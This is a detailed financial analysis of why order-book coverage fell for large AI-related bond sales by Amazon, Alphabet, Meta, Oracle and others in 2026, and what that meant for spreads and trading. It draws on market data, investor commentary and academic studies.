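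Restricting the series to dollar bonds leaves out more than a third of the hyperscaler bonds that Aviva Investors counted up to late June. The share is higher for Alphabet. *Mobilizing Scale Capital to Finance the AI Supercycle* (Joyce, Kendal and Sun, 2026) puts nearly half of the company's debt financing outside the United States.

Much of the fall comes earlier when bonds in other currencies are included. Coverage of Amazon's March sale drops to 2.9 times with its euro bonds included, based on the $158 billion of combined demand that IFR reported. Alphabet's euro and Canadian dollar sales in May had combined coverage of about 2.6 times counting the euro book at its peak, or 2.2 times after investors cut their euro orders. Measured by peak orders, Amazon's July sale was only slightly lower, at 2.5 times. But coverage may normally be lower in these smaller markets than in the dollar market,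 so adding them partway through the year could produce a fall even if demand for hyperscaler bonds had not changed.

The companies behind each figure also change from month to month. BNY acknowledges that its own series might look considerably different if Amazon had sold after Alphabet. It found coverage of hyperscalers' long bonds to be "modestly higher on the year", with Amazon's July sale as the main exception, which shows how much the July result depends on Amazon. BNY's finding does not contradict Apollo's July figure, because BNY's series continues to an Alphabet sale in August and includes only the longer maturities.

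One way around the problem is to compare each company with itself. Peak coverage is available for two or more dollar sales by each of the four hyperscalers:

| Company | Autumn 2025 | First sale of 2026 | Second sale of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 4.9 | 5.2 (February) | – |
| Alphabet | 5.1 | just over 5 (February) | – |
| Meta | 4.2 | 3.8 (April) | – |
| Amazon | 5.3 | 3.4 (March) | 2.5 (July) |

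Only Amazon's coverage fell by a lot. Meta's fell by 8%, Alphabet's barely moved and Oracle's rose. But Oracle and Alphabet made their latest sales in this period in February, so their figures could not reflect any weakening in the spring or summer. Meta's 8% fall is the only evidence of dollar coverage after February at a hyperscaler other than Amazon. The record is consistent with either a broad decline or a modest decline across the group and a much larger one at Amazon.

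### The rest of the investment-grade market

Coverage hardly changed in the wider market. The year-to-date average for investment-grade dollar bond sales slipped from 4.1 times in March to about 4 in July, according to Bloomberg data in Treasury & Risk and Transport Topics.

A year-to-date average changes slowly because each new month is only part of it, but a rough calculation can isolate the later sales. Companies had sold about $500 billion of investment-grade dollar bonds by 10 March, according to MUFG, and about $1.2 trillion by 25 June, according to Joyce and colleagues. If the averages are weighted by sale size, the sales between those dates were covered about 4.0 times, which shows no sign of a general collapse in orders during the spring.

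Up to the end of June, the AI companies' peak orders were close to the market average. The six dollar-denominated sales from Oracle's to SpaceX's drew about $626 billion of peak orders for $157 billion of bonds, also a ratio of 4.0. The companies started the year above the average and slipped below it, but only Amazon's July sale fell far short. It is not clear whether the market average counts peak or final orders. If it counts final orders, the AI companies had already been well below average since March.

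Ma compares the same months as Apollo and reports that coverage for investment-grade bonds overall fell by only about half a point between February and July. Some of that fall probably came from the hyperscalers. Their six sales up to June made up 13% of investment-grade dollar bonds by value. If coverage for a group that size falls by 3 points, an average weighted by size falls by about 0.4 points, even if coverage for other borrowers doesn't change. In a simple average of all sales, so few deals would have almost no effect, and the half-point fall would reflect weaker orders for other borrowers' bonds.

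Hyperscaler coverage fell by about 2.6 points between February and July when measured on peak orders, and by 2.6 to 3.0 points on final orders. Even if the whole half-point came from other borrowers, a market-wide decline would explain at most about a fifth of the fall.

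## How did investors and analysts explain the fall?

Most investors and analysts blamed the fall in coverage on the volume of hyperscaler bonds, and few thought the companies were in danger of default. They disagreed about how the volume reduced orders. Some thought funds were nearing the limit of how much debt they could hold from the same few companies. Others thought buyers were waiting for better prices, or that Amazon had caught them unprepared in July. A smaller group doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the debt. Investors may also have stopped inflating their orders, but hardly anyone offered that explanation.

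Almost everyone who commented had money at stake. Fund managers pay less for new bonds if borrowers believe demand is weak, although wider spreads also reduce the value of the bonds they already own. Banks earn fees from selling bonds and want borrowers and investors to expect the next sale to go well. Bankers' admissions of weak demand are therefore more persuasive than fund managers' complaints about too much supply.

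### Too many bonds from the same few companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold about $194 billion of bonds worldwide in 2026 up to 7 July, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to Murugaboopathy. Other totals from that week differ mainly in what they include. TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026) gives $244 billion because it adds the $50 billion that Nvidia and SpaceX sold. Bloomberg's figure for the same six companies, reposted in Webull's *Big tech tests bond market capacity* (2026), is $182 billion because it counts only dollar bonds. Those bonds made up almost 15% of all US investment-grade issuance in 2026.

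Karen Choi of the asset manager Capital Group said in CTV News' *U.S. corporate AI debt surge tests investor limits as fatigue emerges* (2026) that many pension and insurance investors limit any one company's debt to roughly 2% to 3% of their assets. Richard Woolnough, a fund manager at M&G, argued in Bond Vigilantes' *Big Beautiful Bonds* (2026) that such limits leave even highly rated companies short of new buyers when they suddenly borrow much more. He saw this as a chance to buy good bonds cheaply.

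Slok (2026), in *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?*, reported that hyperscalers' share of the US investment-grade index rose from 2.7% in July 2025 to 4.8% in August 2026, and estimated that it could approach 10% by 2030. The investment adviser Sage Advisory put the companies' dollar debt at more than $360 billion in July 2026, over twice as much as the previous September. Donahue, Lloyd and Talaga (2026), in *Après-moi, le déluge*, valued the US corporate bond index at $7.6 trillion at the end of June. A 4.8% share of that is about $365 billion, which agrees well with Sage's figure.

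However, these index weights suggest that most diversified funds were not yet close to their limits. If five companies share 4.8% of the index, a fund that copies it has only about 1% of its assets in each. A cap of 2% or 3% would prevent further purchases only if the fund already held far more than its index share or counted other investments towards the cap. Loren Moran of Wellington Management said in KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* that some institutions were nearing their limits once they added the bonds of data-centre companies such as Sopaipilla to those of the parent.

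Investors in long bonds probably reached their limits first. Zach Ablon, who runs Goldman Sachs' credit sales desk, said AI companies sold 40% of the investment-grade bonds of 15 years or longer issued in 2026. In the first quarter, he said, about 15 insurers would each order at least $50 million of the 30-year bonds in a large AI sale, but by the end of June only about half as many did. His account, in Goldman Sachs' *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026), is some of the best evidence for the supply explanation. Goldman helped manage Amazon's July sale, so Ablon was well placed to see the orders and had little reason to publicize that they were shrinking. His figures are rough, though, and he did not say which sales they came from.

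Hyperscalers' growing weight in the index also creates demand for their bonds, because funds measured against the index risk falling behind it if they own none and the bonds do well. Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K, told Bloomberg that even a fund with no strong opinion about a company has to buy, because "neutral means you should buy." This demand grows with the amount of debt, but it supports roughly one dollar of orders, rather than five, for each dollar of new bonds.

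Goldman's credit strategists estimated that the market could hold about $510 billion more in hyperscaler bonds. They based this on the three largest borrowers in the index, all US banks, none of which has more than $175 billion of bonds in it. Five hyperscalers at that level would have $875 billion in total, compared with the roughly $365 billion they already have. Amanda Lynam, who leads the research, contrasted the remaining room with the roughly $2 trillion the companies could borrow before their debts became too large for investment-grade ratings. On these estimates, investor demand would limit the companies' borrowing well before their credit ratings did.

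At the pace Goldman forecast in July, the $510 billion would last until about the end of 2027, even if every new bond were in dollars. Goldman expected hyperscalers to sell roughly $250 billion of bonds in 2026, including the $194 billion already sold, and $400 billion in 2027. By September it had raised its 2027 forecast to $420 billion.

Some of Lynam's clients thought the comparison with banks was too generous. They already owned far more technology shares than bank shares, and a long hyperscaler bond took up more of the risk they were willing to take than a short bank bond. But Goldman did not think the market as a whole had run out of room for hyperscaler bonds in July. Its estimate fits a shortage of room at particular insurers and pension funds better than a shortage across the market.

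Moran said investors still had cash but increasingly preferred to spend it outside AI. When the insurance broker Aon sold $13.5 billion of bonds in September, it drew $65 billion of orders, or 4.8 times the amount sold.

Slok and Goldman both had something to sell to investors who worried about concentration. In the same note, Slok recommended European private credit and sports-related financing. Lynam expected private markets to do "the heavy lifting" once public bond investors had bought enough, and Goldman earns fees in those markets too. The index weights are easy to check, but Slok's 10% figure for 2030 and Goldman's $510 billion figure depend on the firms' opinions.

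### Waiting for the next sale

Investors with plenty of room to buy more may still hold back if they expect better terms later. One investor told GlobalCapital that the more bonds hyperscalers sell, the less urgent it is to buy any particular one. Colby Stilson, head of fixed income at the asset manager Brown Advisory, told Murugaboopathy that he did not see the supply going away in the near future.

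Waiting to buy costs a fund very little. A fund that holds Treasuries for three months instead of buying Amazon's new 10-year bond at a spread of 80 basis points gives up a quarter of that spread, or 0.2% of the money invested. A 10-year bond loses roughly 0.08% of its price for every basis point that its spread widens, so the fund comes out ahead if the spread widens by more than about 2.5 basis points before it buys. The spread on Amazon's bond widened by up to 7 basis points within days.

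This is close to how JPMorgan's strategists explained the wider spreads on hyperscaler bonds in mid-July. Ma quotes them as saying investors were "trying to rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance". BNY similarly thought investors wanted enough extra yield to avoid an immediate loss when the same companies sold more bonds.

Sage Advisory had noticed that each very large sale pushed spreads wider, after which they settled and narrowed a little. An investor who expects this has reason to skip the sale and buy a few days later, which shrinks the order book even if the investor ends up owning just as many bonds.

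Several fund managers said they were doing something similar over a longer period. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Can the bond market digest AI hyperscaler supply?* (2026) recommended a small holding of AI bonds and plenty of cash kept back for later purchases. Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management said in September that many investors preferred to keep money available in case spreads widened further. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026), Matt Brill of the asset manager Invesco explained that at the end of November he was still holding cash back because he expected the bonds to get cheaper. All three firms buy bonds and would gain if borrowers believed them, but they were also describing what they did with their clients' money.

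The strategy works only if borrowers are willing to pay more later. Dominique Toublan, head of US credit strategy at Barclays, thought they would be. He said the companies regarded AI investment as existential and might not care much about paying an extra 10 to 30 basis points.

Holding limits and waiting are easy to confuse because the same investor can have both reasons for holding back. Brij Khurana, a portfolio manager at Wellington, said investors "don't want to get too full on a name already" because they knew the companies would be back within months. Such an investor still has room under its limit but is saving it for a later sale.

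A fund at its limit cannot buy more bonds however wide the spread, while a fund waiting for a better price will buy if the spread is wide enough. The $21 billion of orders that Amazon lost in July therefore came from investors who had room for its bonds but wanted a better price, unless those orders were inflated. Amazon's orders also peaked $64 billion lower in July than in March, and either limits or waiting could explain that drop.

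Amazon said it had finished its planned dollar borrowing for the year, but this does not seem to have helped much, perhaps because investors were also waiting for other hyperscalers' bonds or did not entirely believe it.

### The surprise in July

Bank of America's analysts, who had not expected Amazon's July sale, wrote that "Investors are pushing back", according to Fortune. They expected the sale to make investors even less certain about how many AI bonds were coming. They thought the resistance was not too significant so far, because investors mostly expected heavy spending and demand was still robust.

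Toublan agreed that the sale was a surprise and said it was larger than investors had expected. "That surprise cost them some money," he said. He compared hyperscaler investors to diners at a three-star restaurant who know the food will be good but have to pace themselves because they do not know how many courses are coming.

Barclays was one of the four banks that managed Amazon's sale, according to Transport Topics, so Toublan was unusually frank in saying that the timing had cost Amazon money. But blaming the surprise also suits a bank, because it implies that the sale would have gone better with more warning.

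Fund managers had good reason to feel uncertain, because forecasts of hyperscaler borrowing in 2026 differed widely, as the table shows. Bank of America's first forecast is from The DESK's *BofA* (2025), and Barclays' first is from Reuters' *US Corporate Bond Issues to Jump to $2.46 Trillion* (2026). Donahue and colleagues cite the May forecast. The forecasts may not all cover the same companies or kinds of debt.

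| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected borrowing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Bank of America | about $100bn |
| January 2026 | Barclays | $140bn |
| January 2026 | Bank of America | more than $300bn |
| February 2026 | Morgan Stanley | $400bn |
| May 2026 | Barclays | $240bn |
| July 2026 | Goldman Sachs | about $250bn |
| July 2026 | Barclays | up to $285bn |

Funds that relied on Barclays' January forecast would have expected the year's borrowing to be over well before July, while those that relied on Morgan Stanley's would have expected much more to come. The total therefore surprised some investors more than others, but nobody outside the companies and their banks knew when the sales would take place.

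Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors said investors can plan for a large borrowing programme if the company gives clear guidance. If the company returns unexpectedly a few months after its last sale, often at a wider spread, he said, investors lose confidence and want more compensation at the next sale.

Surprise probably reduced demand somewhat, but two other sales suggest that it was not the main cause of the weak orders. Nvidia's June sale also took investors by surprise, but its peak orders were 3.4 times the amount sold. Banks marketed the El Paso bond for several days, yet it received orders for only 1.6 times the amount on offer. Neither sale is directly comparable, because Nvidia had not sold bonds for five years and the El Paso bond had an unfamiliar structure.

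### Doubts about the borrowers

Goldman expected hyperscalers' capital spending to reach about $750 billion in 2026, nearly all of their operating cash flow of roughly $778 billion. That would leave about $28 billion for everything else, including dividends and share buybacks. Goldman expected bonds to pay for about a third of capital spending in 2026 and 35% in 2027, up from 27% in 2025.

Investors could not yet tell whether the spending would pay off. Stilson said in September that he needed to be very confident before buying hyperscaler bonds, because more were coming and he knew little about what the investments would earn. Scott Kimball, who runs fixed income at Loop Capital Asset Management, expected the bonds to fall in value when the economy weakened and investors looked harder at whether the spending was producing earnings.

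The speed of the borrowing worried Matthew Mish, a strategist at UBS. Capacity reported that AI-related debt was growing by roughly $100 billion a quarter on some estimates, a trend that Mish said "would make anyone familiar with credit cycles raise an eyebrow". Lenders have often financed investment booms too freely and regretted it. Donahue and colleagues said investors usually want extra yield from sectors where debt has grown quickly, and gave telecoms and energy as examples.

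Oracle gave investors the clearest reason to worry. On 9 July, S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk (PPC Land, *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit*, 2026). S&P raised its forecast for Oracle's capital spending by 2027 from $60 billion to $95 billion, and expected the revenue to arrive only years later. OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future business, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. If OpenAI failed, Oracle could be left with data centres it could not fill, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use more of their capacity themselves.

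Oracle owed $129.5 billion, about 4.3 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), according to an analysis carried by Euronext (2026). It had also signed roughly $260 billion of data-centre leases.

The downgrade cannot have reduced Amazon's orders, because it came two days after Amazon's sale. Investors already knew about Oracle's negative cash flow and leases, which Oracle had disclosed in June. But if concerns like these had caused the fall in coverage, Oracle would probably have had a weaker order book than Amazon. The debt and cash figures below are from GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*.

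| | Amazon | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| S&P rating in late July | AA | BBB- |
| Debt | $100.7bn | $129.5bn |
| Cash | $147.2bn | $31.9bn |
| Final coverage of latest dollar sale | 1.6 times (July) | 4.3 times (February) |

The five months between the two sales partly explain the difference, and Oracle would probably not have attracted the same orders in July. Price also matters, because a weak borrower can fill its order book by offering a high enough yield. Oracle's new bonds looked cheap next to its existing ones when the sale opened. Coverage is therefore a poor guide to which company is more likely to repay.

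Credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a company's default, are a better measure of that. Insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost a record 203 basis points a year on 21 July, compared with 57 to 78 for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. A year earlier, Oracle's cost had been 38, only 4 more than Alphabet's. Investors had become much more worried about Oracle. Alphabet's cost had also risen, by at least 23 basis points, but some of that may reflect demand for protection against a fall in AI shares, which Ablon said clients were seeking in the credit market.

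Pimco tried to separate the effect of supply from that of credit quality by comparing bonds from the same company in different currencies. Amazon is equally likely to repay its euro and dollar bonds, so worries about Amazon should affect both. Pimco found that Amazon's and Alphabet's dollar bonds had done worse than their euro bonds (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Hyperscalers made up nearly 5% of the dollar investment-grade index but only 1.2% of the euro one.

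This is good evidence that supply mattered, because the borrower is the same in both cases. It is not conclusive, since European investors may judge AI differently and the gap had recently narrowed a little. Pimco also had a financial interest in the answer, because the bonds it had bought in Meta's Louisiana data centre would be more likely to recover from a temporary glut than from a lasting loss of confidence in the borrower.

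Most large bond buyers agreed that default was not the problem. Neil Sutherland of the asset manager Schroders said that for companies such as Amazon and Google it was "not really a credit issue". Brill calculated that hyperscalers had added $365 billion of debt since the end of 2024, while their annual EBITDA had grown by $323 billion. The new debt was about 1.1 times the new earnings, far below Oracle's overall ratio of 4.3. But he expected the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to stay negative until 2029, so the ratio will stay low only if earnings keep growing quickly.

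Credit concerns probably mattered most for the longest bonds. Ablon pointed out that Amazon was selling books online 30 years ago, and said investors were more comfortable lending to AI companies for three, five or ten years than for 30. Even an insurer that doesn't expect Amazon to default may doubt that anyone can judge its business in 2056.

Ablon also described a case in which supply and credit fears would move prices in opposite directions. He thought that if hyperscalers began to cut their spending on AI, their suppliers' shares could fall while hyperscaler bonds rallied, because the hyperscalers would need to borrow less. If investors were mainly afraid that AI would fail, a cut in spending would be more likely to alarm them.

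### Less padding of orders

Coverage can also fall if investors expect less competition and stop ordering more bonds than they want. No investor, analyst or banker quoted in reports on Amazon's July sale seems to have made this argument. Investors and banks were best placed to make it, but an investor who admits to inflating its orders invites banks to assume the next one is inflated too, and a bank's past sales look less impressive if it admits that its February order books were inflated.

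The traders who blamed fast-money accounts for the fall in SpaceX's bonds came closest to explaining the fall in coverage. These accounts buy new bonds to resell them quickly, which is normally a reasonable bet because the spreads on about two-thirds of new US investment-grade bonds tighten within days, according to Bloomberg data reported by 李. But SpaceX's bonds lost money, and the spread on Nvidia's 10-year bond widened by about 5 basis points in its first week. Investors hoping for a quick profit therefore had much less reason to order Amazon's bonds two weeks later. Their absence would lower coverage even if demand from insurers and pension funds didn't change.

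Ablon's evidence about insurers points to weaker long-term demand, but it could also reflect insurers padding their orders less. An insurer that wanted $30 million of bonds and expected to receive half of its order would have ordered $60 million. If it later expected to receive three-quarters, it would have ordered $40 million and dropped out of his count of $50 million orders, even though it still wanted $30 million.

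A drop in padding cannot explain why Amazon had to pay a larger premium over its existing bonds than in March. If investors had wanted the same amount of bonds at the same price and had only padded their orders less, Amazon could have borrowed at much the same spread as before. Less padding may have made coverage fall by more than demand, but demand almost certainly fell too.

### The bankers' reply

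Bankers accepted that investors had become choosier but denied that the market was running out of money. Dan Mead, who heads the Bank of America team that sells investment-grade bonds, told Bloomberg that the market "has proven that it has the ability to absorb large deals". Amazon's July sale was the seventh of at least $25 billion by a technology company in 2026. That was more such sales than in the previous six years combined, and all seven found enough buyers. MUFG also took the oversubscribed order books as evidence that investors were still willing to hold long-dated hyperscaler bonds.

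Mead's business depends on companies continuing to sell bonds. His claim is also narrower than it sounds, because a sale can succeed at a higher yield and with far fewer orders, as Amazon's did. Mead's colleagues in research wrote about investors pushing back that same week, and both accounts could be right.

John Servidea of JPMorgan, another of the banks behind Amazon's sale, also expected the market to absorb the bonds eventually, but said the size and speed of the sales had caused "indigestion". He thought the biggest obstacle was that recent bonds had traded poorly after they were sold.

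According to 李, Mead argued that companies with large financing needs can reduce their costs and risks by borrowing only once or twice a year. That would suit investors who dislike surprises, but each sale would have to be larger and would use up more of a fund's limit at once. Amazon had borrowed more often than that, and its July bond sale was its fifth in four months, counting all currencies.

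## Did lower coverage mean dearer borrowing and weaker trading?

Hyperscalers paid wider spreads as coverage fell, but the extra interest was very small compared with their spending on data centres. Coverage was also a poor predictor of how the bonds would trade. SpaceX's bonds fell after a sale with final coverage of 2.9 times, while the bonds for Meta's El Paso data centre rose after a sale with coverage of 1.6 times.

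On what the fall in coverage meant for borrowing costs, Apollo wrote only that investors "may need wider spreads to absorb additional hyperscaler supply".

### What the companies paid

The broadest evidence on borrowing costs is Murugaboopathy's analysis for Reuters, which uses LSEG data to compare the median spreads on bonds Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold in 2025 with those on bonds they sold in 2026.

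| Maturity | Median spread, 2025 | Median spread, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 years | 30 basis points | 40 basis points |
| 5 to 7 years | 50 | 60 |
| More than 20 years | 108.5 | 118 |

All three medians rose by about 10 basis points. But a change in the mix of borrowers, such as Oracle selling a larger share of the bonds one year, can raise the median even if no company pays more than before. The longest group also combines 30-year bonds with much longer ones, which usually have wider spreads.

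Comparing each company with itself avoids the first problem. For the three companies with comparable figures, the table compares each one's last dollar bond sale of 2025 with its latest up to July 2026.

| Company | Peak coverage | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, November to July | 5.3 to 2.5 times | 40-year bond up 40 basis points, from 85 to 125 |
| Meta, October to April | 4.2 to 3.8 times | 40-year bond up 37 basis points, from 110 to 147 |
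| Oracle, September to February | 4.9 to 5.2 times | up roughly 30 to 50 basis points |

Oracle's figure is an estimate. Spreads on its September bonds had widened by 60 to 80 basis points before narrowing by about 30, and its February bonds priced roughly in line with its existing ones.

The extra that Amazon and Meta paid on their 40-year bonds was therefore about four times the Reuters median for long bonds. Apollo was right that spreads would widen, but the size of the fall in coverage was a poor guide to how much they widened. Meta's spread rose almost as much as Amazon's even though Meta's coverage fell by only 8%, and Oracle's spread rose while its coverage improved.

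The spread on Amazon's long bond in July was about one and a half times the 85 basis points on the 40-year bond in its only dollar sale of 2025. Some accounts exaggerate this increase. Analysts cited in 凤凰网's *科技巨头们发债如喝水，债市说喝不动了* (2026) thought a similar Amazon bond would have had about half the July spread a year earlier, which would mean the spread had doubled.

Reuters also found that the median new-issue concession rose from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 basis points in 2026. The latest reading came from an Amazon sale, so this is better evidence about Amazon than about hyperscalers in general. Oracle had paid almost no concession in February.

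Even for Amazon, the concession measures only part of the cost. Sage Advisory estimated that the July sale widened the spread by about 20 basis points on a 30-year bond that Amazon had sold earlier in the year. If a company's existing bonds fall in price because it is selling more, it has to pay a higher yield on the new ones even if the concession stays the same.

### What 12 basis points costs

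A concession of 12 basis points on $25 billion of bonds costs $30 million a year. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, which is about $30 million every 80 minutes. If the same concession applied to all eight tranches of Amazon's July sale, the extra interest would total roughly $440 million by the time the last bond matured in 2066.

Using the full increase in Amazon's spread since November gives a higher estimate. If every tranche cost 40 basis points more, as the 40-year bond did, Amazon would pay an extra $100 million a year, or 0.05% of its planned capital spending for 2026. Spreads on the shorter bonds probably rose by less.

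Twelve basis points on the $194 billion of bonds that the four companies had sold by 7 July would cost them about $233 million a year. That is 0.03% of the roughly $750 billion that Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to spend on capital projects in 2026.

In *The Market Is Asking Questions*, Slok (2026) wondered whether borrowing costs could rise until new data centres no longer earned enough to be worth building. An extra 12 basis points is very unlikely to do that. Bonds that finance a single data centre are a more realistic concern. The El Paso bonds priced 62.5 basis points wider than those for Meta's Louisiana project. The wider spread adds about $78 million a year to borrowing costs, or about 0.6% of the roughly $14 billion needed to build the campus, which is enough to matter to the project's return or to the rent Meta pays.

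### How the bonds traded after the sales

Murugaboopathy found comparable prices for 91 hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026. On 28 July, 78 of them had a higher yield than when the companies sold them, which means they had lost value. The median increase in yield was about 22 basis points.

Those yields don't show how much of the loss was due to the companies, because yields also rise when government borrowing costs rise, even if investors think no worse of the company. The Treasury yields used to price the Louisiana bonds in October and the El Paso bonds in July differed by about 33 basis points. That difference could easily account for a 22-basis-point rise in a company's yield.

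Apple's record $17 billion bond sale in April 2013 shows how large this effect can be. Euromoney's *Long-dated bonds* reports that the 30-year bonds lost 12 points in two months, after interest rates rose on talk that the Federal Reserve would buy fewer bonds. Apple was in no financial trouble.

Bloomberg's analysis in Advisor Perspectives avoids the problem by comparing spreads. In mid-July, about 79% of the hyperscaler bonds sold since early 2025 had a wider spread than on their first day of trading. Hyperscaler bonds were among the worst performers in every market where the companies had sold them. Their prices had fallen by an average of 3.3 points since issue, but interest payments offset more than half of that loss, leaving a total return of minus 1.4%.

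The weakness in hyperscaler bonds does not seem to come from a general fall in corporate bonds. On 17 July the average spread on US investment-grade technology bonds was 83 basis points, compared with 76 for the whole investment-grade index, according to MUFG. A year earlier, the largest technology companies had some of the tightest spreads in the market.

李 reported that spreads on about two-thirds of new US investment-grade bonds tighten within days. But spreads on the June and July bonds from Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon all widened.

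If each sale had an independent one-in-three chance of trading badly, all three would do so about 4% of the time. But the three sales took place within about three weeks, so the same crowded market could have hurt all of them. They are good evidence of a weak period for large AI bonds, but we can't learn much about coverage from them.

Putting coverage next to early trading makes the lack of a pattern clearer.

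| Sale | Coverage | Later trading |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, February | just over 5 (peak) | longer bonds' spreads tighter by late June |
| Oracle, February | 4.3 (final) | 40-year spread about 45 basis points wider within four weeks |
| Nvidia, June | 3.4 (peak) | 10-year about 5 wider after a week |
| SpaceX, June | 2.9 (final) | 30-year up to 28 wider after two days |
| Amazon, November 2025 | 2.7 (final) | from 2 tighter to 4 wider after four days |
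| Amazon, July | 1.6 (final) | 10-year up to 7 wider within days |
| El Paso, July | 1.6 (final) | about 27 tighter on the first day |

Oracle had the highest final coverage in the table, but the spread on its 40-year bond widened the most. The El Paso bonds tied for the lowest coverage and performed best in early trading. Seven sales, measured over periods from a day to more than four months, are not enough to rule out a weak relationship between coverage and later trading, but they do show that a large order book was not a reliable sign that a bond would rise in price.

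### Why SpaceX's bonds fell and the El Paso bonds rose

Pricing relative to similar bonds explains most of the initial difference. SpaceX sold its bonds at tighter spreads than Oracle's were trading at, GlobalCapital reported, although both companies had ratings in the BBB range. Within three days, SpaceX's spreads had moved closer to Oracle's, according to Advisor Perspectives. The El Paso bonds, by contrast, initially yielded about 40 basis points more than the Louisiana bonds, their closest comparison, and most of that gap soon closed.

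Spreads on Amazon's July bonds widened despite the extra yield they offered, partly because its existing bonds were also getting cheaper. Jack Daley of TwentyFour Asset Management said hyperscaler bonds could look cheap for their ratings and "stay cheap if the supply continues".

SpaceX's bonds also kept falling after the first few days. The table combines MUFG's spreads with GlobalCapital's prices per $100 of face value.

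| Maturity | Spread at sale | Spread on 17 July | Price at sale | Price on 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year | 110 basis points | 142 | 99.9 | 97.7 |
| 7-year | 130 | 170 | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| 10-year | 140 | 192 | 99.8 | 94.7 |
| 20-year | 165 | 234 | 99.9 | 91.2 |
| 30-year | 175 | 238 | 99.5 | 89.7 |

At those prices, investors who had bought the whole $25 billion would have lost about $1.2 billion, or 4.9%, before interest. Higher Treasury yields caused some of the loss, but the wider spread accounts for roughly 8 of the nearly 10 points lost on the 30-year bond. GlobalCapital made a similar argument by comparing SpaceX with Amazon, whose new 30-year and 40-year bonds had lost only about two points and whose spreads had barely widened. However, Amazon sold its bonds two weeks after SpaceX, when part of the rise in Treasury yields had already happened.

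The type of holder probably also mattered. Traders blamed SpaceX's early losses on investors who had bought to resell quickly, while the El Paso banks favoured pension funds and insurers. Judged by coverage alone, SpaceX's bonds should have traded better than El Paso's, because its banks could have turned away 66% of their final orders and still sold every bond, compared with 37% for El Paso.

More orders do not help the banks much if they cannot tell which investors will sell. A heavily covered sale may even attract more short-term buyers, who expect other investors to want the bonds afterwards. The El Paso bonds came from an unfamiliar company and offered a high yield, which may have put off some of those buyers before the banks allocated the bonds.

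Short-term selling is a less convincing explanation for the weakness of SpaceX's bonds in July. Investors who planned to sell within days should mostly have done so by then, yet the 30-year spread widened by another 35 basis points after 25 June. The cost of insuring SpaceX's debt against default also rose, from 137 basis points when it sold the bonds to 164 about a month later. Investors seem to have become more worried about the company itself, and its shares had fallen below their flotation price.

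### What academic studies found

The most relevant study of order books, *Orderbook demand for corporate bonds* (Krebbers, Marshall and colleagues, 2022), found that strong demand lowers borrowing costs, but only slightly. It used final order books for 1,846 tranches of euro investment-grade bonds sold by non-financial Western European companies between 2001 and 2020. Average coverage was 3.8 times and the median was 3.2.

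The researchers then compared coverage with the new-issue premium, another name for the concession, on nearly 870 tranches, allowing for differences such as rating, spread, maturity and size. An increase in coverage of one standard deviation, or about 2.5 times the amount sold, was associated with a premium about 1.5 basis points lower. That saves the issuer only about €116,000 a year on the average tranche of €785 million, though the researchers call the effect economically large.

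At that rate, the fall in hyperscalers' final coverage between February and July would have added less than 2 basis points to the concession. The Reuters median rose by almost 10 basis points. The comparison is rough because hyperscaler sales are many times larger than those in the study, but it suggests that the usual link with coverage explains only part of the rise.

High coverage can also occur when borrowing is expensive. Average coverage in the study was highest in 2009, at 5.5 times, when companies were still paying wide spreads after the financial crisis. Investors were moving money out of shares and into safer bonds with high yields. Across the whole sample, a spread one percentage point wider was associated with an order book about 9% larger.

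Krebbers and colleagues also found some evidence that investors tire of frequent borrowers. Coverage averaged 4.3 times for the companies that sold bonds least often and 3.3 times for those that sold most often. The difference shrank considerably, but did not disappear, when they adjusted for other characteristics of the company and the bond. They did not test whether high coverage led to better trading after the sale.

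Research on allocation gives a better idea of what banks learn from an order book. *Overallocation and secondary market outcomes in corporate bond offerings* (Bessembinder, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2022) studied deals in which banks sold investors more bonds than the borrower was issuing. The banks then had to buy back the extra bonds in the market, which helped support the price. Unlike banks that sell shares, they had no formal system for tracking investors who resold quickly.

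Institutions sold more of these bonds than usual after they were issued. *Overallocation and Secondary Market Outcomes in Corporate Bond Offerings* (2020), an earlier version of the study, also found that the bonds rose less in price despite the banks' purchases. A related paper, *Syndicate Structure, Primary Allocations, and Secondary Market Outcomes in Corporate Bond Offerings* (2020), found that banks used overallocation for deals with weaker or less certain demand in later trading, which fits the idea that banks learn useful information while collecting orders.

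Banks therefore seem able to predict weak trading to some extent, but they know who placed each order, how large it was and often the spread at which the investor would withdraw the order. A published coverage ratio includes none of this. The banks' own purchases also make the first few days of trading a less reliable test of demand, because those purchases can hold up the price of a bond that other investors are selling.

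Very large bond sales can cost issuers more regardless of coverage. Adelson and Wang (2021), in *Liquidity and price pressure in the corporate bond market*, compared very large bonds with smaller ones. The large bonds were easier to trade, which should have lowered their yields, but they had higher spreads than bonds from similar companies. The issuers' existing bonds also lost value, much as Sage described after Amazon's July sale.

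A large bond sale can also lower the prices of other companies' bonds. Newman and Rierson (2004) studied the bonds of European telecoms companies, which, like the hyperscalers, borrowed heavily to pay for new technology. They estimated that a €15.5 billion sale by Deutsche Telekom temporarily lowered the value of €100 billion of telecoms debt by about €273 million, or 0.27%. The effect did not seem to come from any new information about Deutsche Telekom's finances.

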